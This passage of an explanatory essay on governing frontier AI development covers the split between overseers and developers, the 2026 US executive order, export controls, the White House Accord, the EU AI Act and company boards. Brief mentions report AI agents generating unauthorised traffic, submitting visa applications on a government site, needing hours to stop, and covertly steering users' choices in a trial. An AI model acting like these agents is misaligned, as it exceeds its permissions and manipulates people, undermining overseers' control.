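# Who directs frontier AI development: overseers, developers and the division of authority

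## What it means to direct AI development and what it means to run it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that anyone who manages the risks of such a system must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the uses its makers intended.

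A few companies do most frontier AI development, and the harms they might cause would also affect people outside them. Governments, legislators and researchers have therefore proposed various ways to assign authority over the work. In many of these proposals, overseers decide what the work is for, approve its main stages and can halt it, while technical experts run it.

Company law draws a similar line. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own commentary, describes the directors' duty as one to "manage or oversee the management" of the company. Under the statute, a board may therefore run the business itself or supervise the people who run it.

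### Directing, running and stopping

The developer is the company or project team that trains and runs a frontier model, including its technical managers. Operational control is day-to-day command of the people, computers and methods involved in the work. It includes deciding which engineer works on what, how many chips an experiment gets and which fault to fix first. Directive authority is the right to set aims and limits for the work and to order the developer to do or not do something. Someone with directive authority might tell a developer to build a model for vaccine research and forbid it to work on offensive cyber tools, without ever reading any code.

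Stop authority is the narrower right to halt training, internal use or release, without the right to say what should happen instead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving it to an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, for a short published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor could refuse these actions but could not tell the laboratory to train a smaller model or to move its engineers to safety research.

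*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, divides the work slightly differently. It separates deciding from doing and reviewing, and splits deciding into two parts. "Authorization" is the approval of go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, which falls clearly within directive authority. "Direction-setting" covers which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. That extends further into the laboratory's work than most advocates of public direction would want, which suggests that people can agree on the word "direct" and mean different things by it.

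Advice, audit and regulation can all influence a developer without directing it. An adviser's recommendations are not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the example of the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the American president on nuclear matters during the Manhattan Project. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a present-day American agency, has somewhat more power, because the Department of Energy must give it access to nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, though the department may reject them.

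An auditor compares what an organisation did with what it had undertaken to do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes checks that compare actual deployment decisions with the company's stated thresholds and look for cases in which the company halted or changed a decision because of its safety framework. The auditor takes the thresholds as given. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026, are outside examiners with lasting, employee-level access to a developer's systems and staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome them but class them as auditors, since an examiner who cannot halt anything can only look and report.

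Regulation by general rules governs how every developer in a class must behave but leaves decisions about any particular model to the developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two such state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require a developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk and then follow its own plan, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. The boundary between regulation and direction is not perfectly sharp. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, makes general rules but goes beyond them when it decides whether to license an individual plant.

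### Two meanings of "civilian"

Proposals for overseeing AI often call for civilian control, but two meanings of "civilian" are easily confused. The word usually means someone outside the armed forces, and is also used more loosely for someone outside a particular profession, as when police officers or doctors speak of the public.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example of civilian oversight by people who are not outsiders to the profession. She considers a project in which the American government takes over the building of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas), and she recommends a "civilian-led" board of technical experts who can assess whether a model is safe. The reverse is also possible, since a general with no training in machine learning is an outsider to the profession but not a civilian.

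A civilian overseer is an official, board member or trustee who has authority over the work but belongs neither to the armed forces nor to the developer's technical staff. A civilian overseer may be an expert, but a lay overseer lacks expert knowledge of how engineers build and test AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between theoretical authority, which is expertise in a field, and practical authority, which concerns what people are to do. A person can have one without the other, and most arguments about lay overseers concern how much that matters.

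### The powers of an overseer

An overseer can direct AI development through six powers: setting aims, setting risk tolerance, approving checkpoints, appointing and dismissing people, funding, and ordering a halt. Few proposals give an overseer all six. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would rule on the technical safety of training and using models, but would have no say in the government's strategic use of them.

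Setting aims can mean choosing what to build or whether to keep building it. In a government project, the largest such choice would be whether to race rival states to AGI or to give up the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can run it safely. Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker accepts in return for a given benefit. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The American government's voluntary risk framework for AI contains no such figure and recommends that companies determine their own tolerances.

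A checkpoint is a point in development that the developer needs an overseer's approval to pass. (Engineers also use the word for a saved copy of a partly trained model.) In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, the technical team presents a safety case at each checkpoint, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The board then votes, and if the team cannot make the case, the project does not proceed. She doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

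The power to appoint and dismiss applies to people rather than plans. It can also undo other safeguards, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Funding also gives influence, since legislatures can attach conditions to the public programmes they fund. Frontier training uses enormous amounts of computing power, so whoever controls the computing budget strongly influences the pace. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by AI researchers that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is made today.

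Ordering a halt may be technically the simplest power to exercise. Hastings-Woodhouse calls pausing a single training run uncomplicated, but she would also cut the project's data centres off from outside networks for security. The president therefore could not stop a run remotely and would have to give the order through a designated person inside.

### From plan to release

Bringing a model to the public involves roughly six decisions. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which the model learns from a large amount of data. Post-training shapes how the model behaves and adds safety features.

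| Stage | What someone must decide | Who knows the relevant facts | Can the decision be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | What to build, how large, with which data and design | Research leads, who are partly guessing | Yes, until training starts, though design choices harden early |
| Pre-training | Whether to start, continue or scale up the run | Engineers watching the run | They can stop the run but not recover its cost |
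| Post-training | Which behaviour to reward, which safeguards to add | Training and evaluation teams | Mostly, by retraining from an earlier copy, if someone spots the fault |
| Internal deployment | Whether staff may use the model, and for what | Safety and security teams | The developer can withdraw access but cannot undo a theft or sabotage |
| Wider permissions | Whether the model may reach the internet, use more computing power or work under lighter monitoring | Staff who read the monitoring reports | The developer can revoke permissions but not what the model did with them |
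| Public release | Who may use the model, and with which protections | The developer at first, then users and outside researchers | Partly, if the model runs on the developer's computers; no, once anyone can download it |

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own organisation before or without public release, is the part of AI development that outsiders see least. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Models at this stage often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the systems that test models for safety. If someone steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer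 loses control of the model. An overseer with power only over public releases would have no say in how developers use or secure their models internally.

At almost every stage, the first people to learn of a danger work for the developer. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that businesses that use AI should have more say over how it acts within their own operations. But it makes an exception for decisions on release, conceding that the provider may see jumps in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that no customer could reliably observe in time. Developers do not always understand what they see, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

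Decisions in the early rows of the table can be hard to reverse, even though a cancelled training run harms nobody outside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that basic architectural choices become locked in during design, and that for AI agents the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment. An overseer who intervenes at the planning stage can still change nearly everything, but has to rely on forecasts, and new capabilities sometimes surprise even the developer. Waiting until release gives the overseer better information but less opportunity to change the system.

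Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that control over an irreversible decision has to come before it is made. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the voting rules reflect whether a decision can be reversed, with a simple majority for something like a change in reporting requirements and a supermajority for the internal deployment of a newly trained model. Control is harder when events move quickly. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. No board could have met in that time, which suggests that overseers control wider permissions mostly through what they decide before granting them.

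Most developers have written rules for decisions of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and ten earned at least half marks for their protocols on whether to go ahead with development and deployment. But nine of the twelve scored 25 per cent or less for assigning ownership of risks, and only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners.

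### Formal and real authority

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent is usually a person or an organisation, but a company can also delegate to an AI agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe several of these relationships around frontier AI, in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. In each relationship, the agent may know more than the principal and have stronger reasons to press ahead. Political scientists use the term "competence-control trade-off" for the claim that more capable agents are harder to control and that tighter control makes them less capable.

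*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws the distinction that matters most for overseers, between formal authority and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, under law, contract or charter. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often lies with whoever holds the information. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. This can happen without laziness or bad faith. If a principal knows little about the options and wants roughly what the agent wants, she does best to accept the agent's proposal, because an uninformed choice of her own could easily be worse. Principals also tend to defer when they are overloaded or a decision is urgent.

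A board that votes at every checkpoint could end up in this position. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86 per cent of participants' choices were for the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. One trial with AI advisers does not show how a board would treat advice from its own engineers. Still, having the final choice throughout seems to have done little to protect the participants, so a right to decide may give little control to someone who cannot judge the matter.

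## Who directs and who runs frontier AI development today

In the United States, the company that built a frontier model usually decides when to release it. Federal officials can examine some models before release, and state officials can demand reports, but neither can ordinarily order a developer to delay a release. The European Commission has stronger powers over models sold in Europe. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also given some authority over their managers to a committee and a trust, respectively. The important facts about each arrangement are who may give an order, what it may cover, whether the developer has to obey, and how much the person giving it knows about AI.

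### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a way for federal agencies to examine powerful models early. The order deals with one danger, the use of AI to break into computer systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already shown this danger by finding thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic delayed releasing the model and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could repair the weaknesses before criminals learned of them.

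Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

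The 30 days of access run up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", the selected organisations that receive it early. Public release may come later, although commentators usually describe the arrangement as a month's access before public release. The government also helps choose those partners, which gives it some influence over who can use a model first, but it has no say over whether the model should be used at all.

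The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control over the timing of public release. Under an earlier draft, the period would have been 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period benefits developers, but it leaves officials little time to act on anything alarming they find, and the order gives them no power to do so.

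Much of the criticism concerns the NSA director's role. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that only the second step is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." On his reading, the NSA applies the label through a classified test that developers cannot see or contest. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulatory body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that secrecy may allow the government to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. One office therefore both sets and applies the standard, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if the standard had changed.

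There is some justification for keeping the tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. The label also places little burden on a developer as long as everything that follows from it is voluntary. But WilmerHale's lawyers expect parts of the scheme to appear in government purchasing rules and private contracts, and a label that developers cannot contest would matter much more then.

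The NSA employs many specialists in computer intrusion, so the order gives the technical judgment to people who probably understand the subject. They are not specialists in every danger from AI, and the order does not ask them to assess biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The NSA is also part of the Department of War and has traditionally been led by generals and admirals, so the official who makes the main decision under the order may not be a civilian.

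The public knows little about how the framework works in practice. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government would not publish the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller laboratories. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

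The Commerce Department manages the reviews. It had already agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had gone through the voluntary process by October. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the department's small testing centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

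### The export-control order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration gave a developer a binding instruction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Officials had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way.

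The legal basis was separate from the executive order. The June order ruled out reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing, but it left intact departments' existing legal powers, including Commerce's control over exports. A developer that relied on the promise of a voluntary framework could therefore still face a licence requirement from another part of the government.

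The letter covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The order therefore applied inside the laboratory, unlike most oversight schemes. On paper, it did not forbid Anthropic to train models or serve American customers.

The rule restricted who could use the models, but in practice it led to a temporary worldwide suspension. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on the day of the letter. The company had found it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release about the dispute.

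The controls lasted less than three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that he was withdrawing them after his department evaluated the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Lutnick, a former head of a financial firm, had officials to advise him but did not need expertise in AI to sign the letter or withdraw it.

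In the statement that EIN Presswire carried, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An export-control letter does not obviously meet that description. It addresses one company, and the law behind it exists to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so the power is poorly suited to stopping an unsafe release that is purely domestic.

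The government was less forceful with OpenAI. DW reports that officials asked the company to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI had the formal right to refuse, but the request was hard to ignore because the government had just shut down a competitor's product.

### The White House Accord

Trump returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when he signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

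The companies pledged to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked, and form a board committee at each company to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* mentions a further pledge that executives would meet regularly to set industry best practices. The government does not choose the auditor or sit on the committee. If the auditor finds that a control has failed, the company's directors decide how to respond.

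Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

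Some officials think the accord has more force than it appears to. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office and helps lead its work on AI, told Curi that he opposed fixed legislation because it could quickly become obsolete. She reports that he and others believe the securities law consequences of audits and direct reports to corporate boards are severe enough to rival ordinary government oversight. Their reasoning seems to be that directors who have received a bad audit can no longer claim ignorance and risk legal trouble if they then mislead investors.

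This could make directors more careful. But securities law protects investors, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not investors in the company that made it. A board could read an alarming report, disclose it accurately to shareholders and approve the release anyway. The argument also depends on the auditor having a demanding standard to apply, but the accord lets companies set their own internal standards.

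The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December between the administration and the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring models to keep them from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then. The auditors could therefore be at work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

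### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Clayton is a civilian and a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, during Trump's first term. He has long experience of regulating companies but is not an expert in AI.

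Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ferguson is a lawyer, while Kupor and Michael made their careers on the business side of technology. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. It also lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants, and nobody on the list is an AI researcher.

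The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to finish its work. Its final report should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much. For part of the analysis, the Force turned to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which will examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

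Members divided the rest of the work among themselves. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the accord's implementation. Sacks, who objected to the 90-day review, leads a study of risk. According to Curi, Sacks and Michael are among those in the administration who worry about slowing development, while Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight.

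The Force's announced functions do not include ordering a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton has said that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department. Two Democratic members of Congress have criticised the arrangement, Lori Trahan because Congress has not authorised it and Josh Gottheimer because it might turn out to be a public-relations exercise.

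Its leaders nevertheless speak as though they could give orders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes their warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In one case to which the warning could apply, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026. Clayton said in a television interview, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence.

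Clayton did not cite a legal power for that instruction, and he may not have needed one. A company will hesitate to refuse a man who reports to the president and sits beside the chairman of the FTC. So someone can have some real authority over a developer without formal authority, at least when the request is easy to meet and concerns an embarrassment already in the newspapers. It is much less clear that a telephone call would make a company give up a profitable release.

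The Force may also give the government better information. Michael is developing a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Clayton has said the group is considering whether to make these reports compulsory. That would fill an important gap, because the government now often depends on developers to volunteer bad news, but the company would still decide what to do next.

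Enforcement has developed separately. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a group within the Justice Department, announced on 5 November, that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. The group will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures, which could matter to developers. But prosecutors generally act after someone has broken the law, and a developer can release a very dangerous model without doing so.

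### Binding law in Europe and the American states

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.

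Article 93 comes closest to a stop authority. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power has limits. The Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a model, and withdrawal and recall are remedies for models already on the market. An order would apply to the European market, so an American company could still train the model, use it internally and sell it at home. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission once a model reaches a legal threshold, or once they know that it will, which at least gives officials a chance to ask questions early.

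The commissioners need no expertise in AI. The Commission's AI Office, which has technical staff, does the work. The Act also provides for a scientific panel, whose members must be independent and have scientific or technical expertise. They advise and can alert the office to a model that poses a serious risk, but the Commission makes the decisions.

American states with frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and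 $3 million for later ones.

The bill the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Under both laws, officials can punish a developer for hiding an incident or ignoring its own safety plan, but they cannot block a model's release.

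Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who would check AI models. SB 813, as introduced, provided for the attorney general to designate private organisations to certify models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, but developers who went without it would face greater legal risk. AB 1405, as introduced, provided for a state register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. Neither bill, in that form, gave an official the power to stop a model, though a good register could make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor who would go easy on it.

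### Inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to block a release. The company announced in September 2024 that the group would become an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members named at the time were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

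The committee's authority gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and obtained safety commitments, including one that the committee could require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee is part of the foundation, and Kolter joined the foundation's board but did not become a director of the business.

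The committee is unusual in combining an expert chair, the power to act before release, and commitments from OpenAI to public officials about the committee's powers. But it is part of the organisation it oversees, and it learns about a model largely from the staff who built it. Outsiders also have trouble judging how it behaves. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, which is understandable but leaves the public knowing little beyond the formal rule.

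Anthropic chose a less direct method, creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust, the number they elect would grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees cannot order the company to stop training or hold back a release, but if they think it is behaving recklessly, they can appoint different directors, who can overrule or replace the managers.

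This power is considerable but slow, so it is better suited to disagreements about the company's general direction than to urgent decisions. Boards also do not always prevail when they dismiss executives, as the 2023 dispute at OpenAI showed. A sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also makes the trustees' authority depend on the tolerance of investors whose interests they may have to override.

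The trustees have come mostly from public policy and charitable work. In early 2026 they included Neil Buddy Shah, who leads a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading AI safety researcher, left in 2024. The trustees are therefore better able to judge character, institutions and risk than model evaluations. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could supply some of the missing technical knowledge.

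### Who can give a binding order before release

| Arrangement | Who may give an order | What it may cover | Does it bind the developer? | Overseer's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | NSA director decides which models are covered | Early access for up to 30 days | The label needs no consent; access is voluntary | Strong in cyber operations, through agency staff |
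| Export controls | Commerce secretary | Transfer of a model abroad or to foreign nationals, including employees | Yes, before or after release | None required |
| White House Accord | No outside official; each company's board reviews the audits | Internal controls and audits | No | Auditors and directors of the company's choosing |
| Super Intelligence Force | No stated power to give orders | Recommendations, coordination, incident reporting | No | Law, business and security |
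| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, testing, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, within the European market, without prior approval of releases | Technical staff and an expert panel; none required of commissioners |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials, mainly through penalties | Published safety plans and incident reports | Yes, but with no power to stop a model | None required of the attorney general |
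| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, inside OpenAI's foundation | Safety measures, delay or halt of a release | Yes, before release | An expert chair; other members vary |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by electing and removing directors | Membership of the board | Yes, but it does not reach releases directly | Mostly policy, law and global health |

Outside authorities rarely give developers binding orders, and even more rarely do so before a release. None of the American arrangements was designed to let an official block a model's release because it is unsafe. The Commerce Department could use export controls before a release, but when it restricted a frontier model in June 2026, customers were already using it. The European Commission can force a dangerous model off the European market, but developers do not need its permission to release a model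 there.

Expertise and authority also tend to belong to different people. The NSA's specialists can test a model but cannot delay it. The commerce secretary has the power to restrict a model but cannot test it himself. OpenAI's committee, which is part of the company, comes closest to having both.

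## The case for civilian direction without technical expertise

One long-established view of government holds that the right to direct dangerous work comes from holding an office that answers to the public. On this view, Howard Lutnick did not need expertise in AI to be entitled to restrict Anthropic's models, though such expertise helps an official use that right well.

In the usual account of how democracies control their armed forces, civilians direct the military without needing its technical expertise. Congress applied a version of this arrangement to atomic energy in 1946. More recently, writers on AI have drawn on such examples to design projects in which governments would direct the development of very advanced AI systems.

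### The argument from accountability

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about frontier AI expose everyone to serious risks, including people who have no dealings with the developer.
2. Only officials who answer to the public may impose risks of that kind on it.
3. Expertise helps a person predict what will happen, but gives nobody a right to decide for others.
4. Therefore experts should advise officials and run the work, and officials should direct it.

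The claim about expertise is probably the easiest to defend. An epidemiologist may know better than anyone how many deaths closing the schools would prevent, but that does not entitle her to close them. Children would also lose lessons and parents would lose wages, and she cannot use epidemiology to decide how to weigh those losses against the deaths prevented. Similarly, an engineer might estimate the chance that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, but the engineer has no more right than the other people whose lives are at stake to decide whether to accept that chance for the sake of better medicines. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver on the same point: "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge."

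The claim that only accountable officials may impose such risks is harder to establish. Carmakers expose strangers to danger every day, and no minister directs the design of their cars. A defender can reply that legislatures have already set the terms on which carmakers do this, and that courts can compensate the victims of a crash but could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions. This reply supports official direction of the few decisions that might lead to such a catastrophe, but it gives much less reason for officials to direct the rest.

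Even if all the premises are true, they do not make a lack of technical expertise a qualification, since an elected physicist would satisfy them as well as an elected lawyer. They also leave open how closely officials should direct the work. A legislature that passed a general safety law and left everything else to developers would still be an accountable body deciding what risks the public must bear. Someone who wants officials to rule on particular models must also argue that general rules cannot keep up with the technology. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what works and has little to do with legitimacy.

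Accountability also comes in degrees. A president answers directly to voters, while an appointee such as Jay Clayton answers to them only through the president. People in other countries bear some of the risk from American models but cannot vote in American elections.

### Huntington's division of labour

Civilian control of the military is the oldest form of this problem. The public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to soldiers who know more about fighting than the government does. The country then needs a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only that, a difficulty Feaver calls the "civil–military problematique."

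Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, gave the classic answer in his 1957 book *The Soldier and the State*. According to Classics of Strategy, he recommended "objective control", in which civilians decide policy and grand strategy, and officers decide how to conduct operations. In return for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics and obey "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state".

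Huntington thought this arrangement would make the military safer and better at its job. Officers with a secure field of their own have less reason to seek political power and come to see obedience as part of being a professional. If he was right, the competence-control trade-off is much less severe than it looks, because the autonomy that makes officers competent also makes them easier to control.

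He contrasted this with "subjective control", in which civilians try to make the military safe by increasing their own power over it. But civilians are never a single body, so in practice one party, class or branch of government gains power over the army and uses it against its rivals. Officers who want to advance then have to take sides.

Huntington (1956), in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, argued that the American Constitution had come to obstruct civilian control of the military in the twentieth century, although people commonly said it guaranteed such control. He objected mainly that the president and Congress share authority over the armed forces, which lets officers appeal from one to the other and tempts them into politics. AI developers can likewise appeal from one authority to another when the White House, Congress, several agencies and the states all claim some authority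 over them.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn wrote *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021) for senior leaders, and the National Defense University includes it in a set of readings for senior officers. They say American officers usually start out expecting Huntington's division of labour. A journalist described the officers' view to them as "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us."

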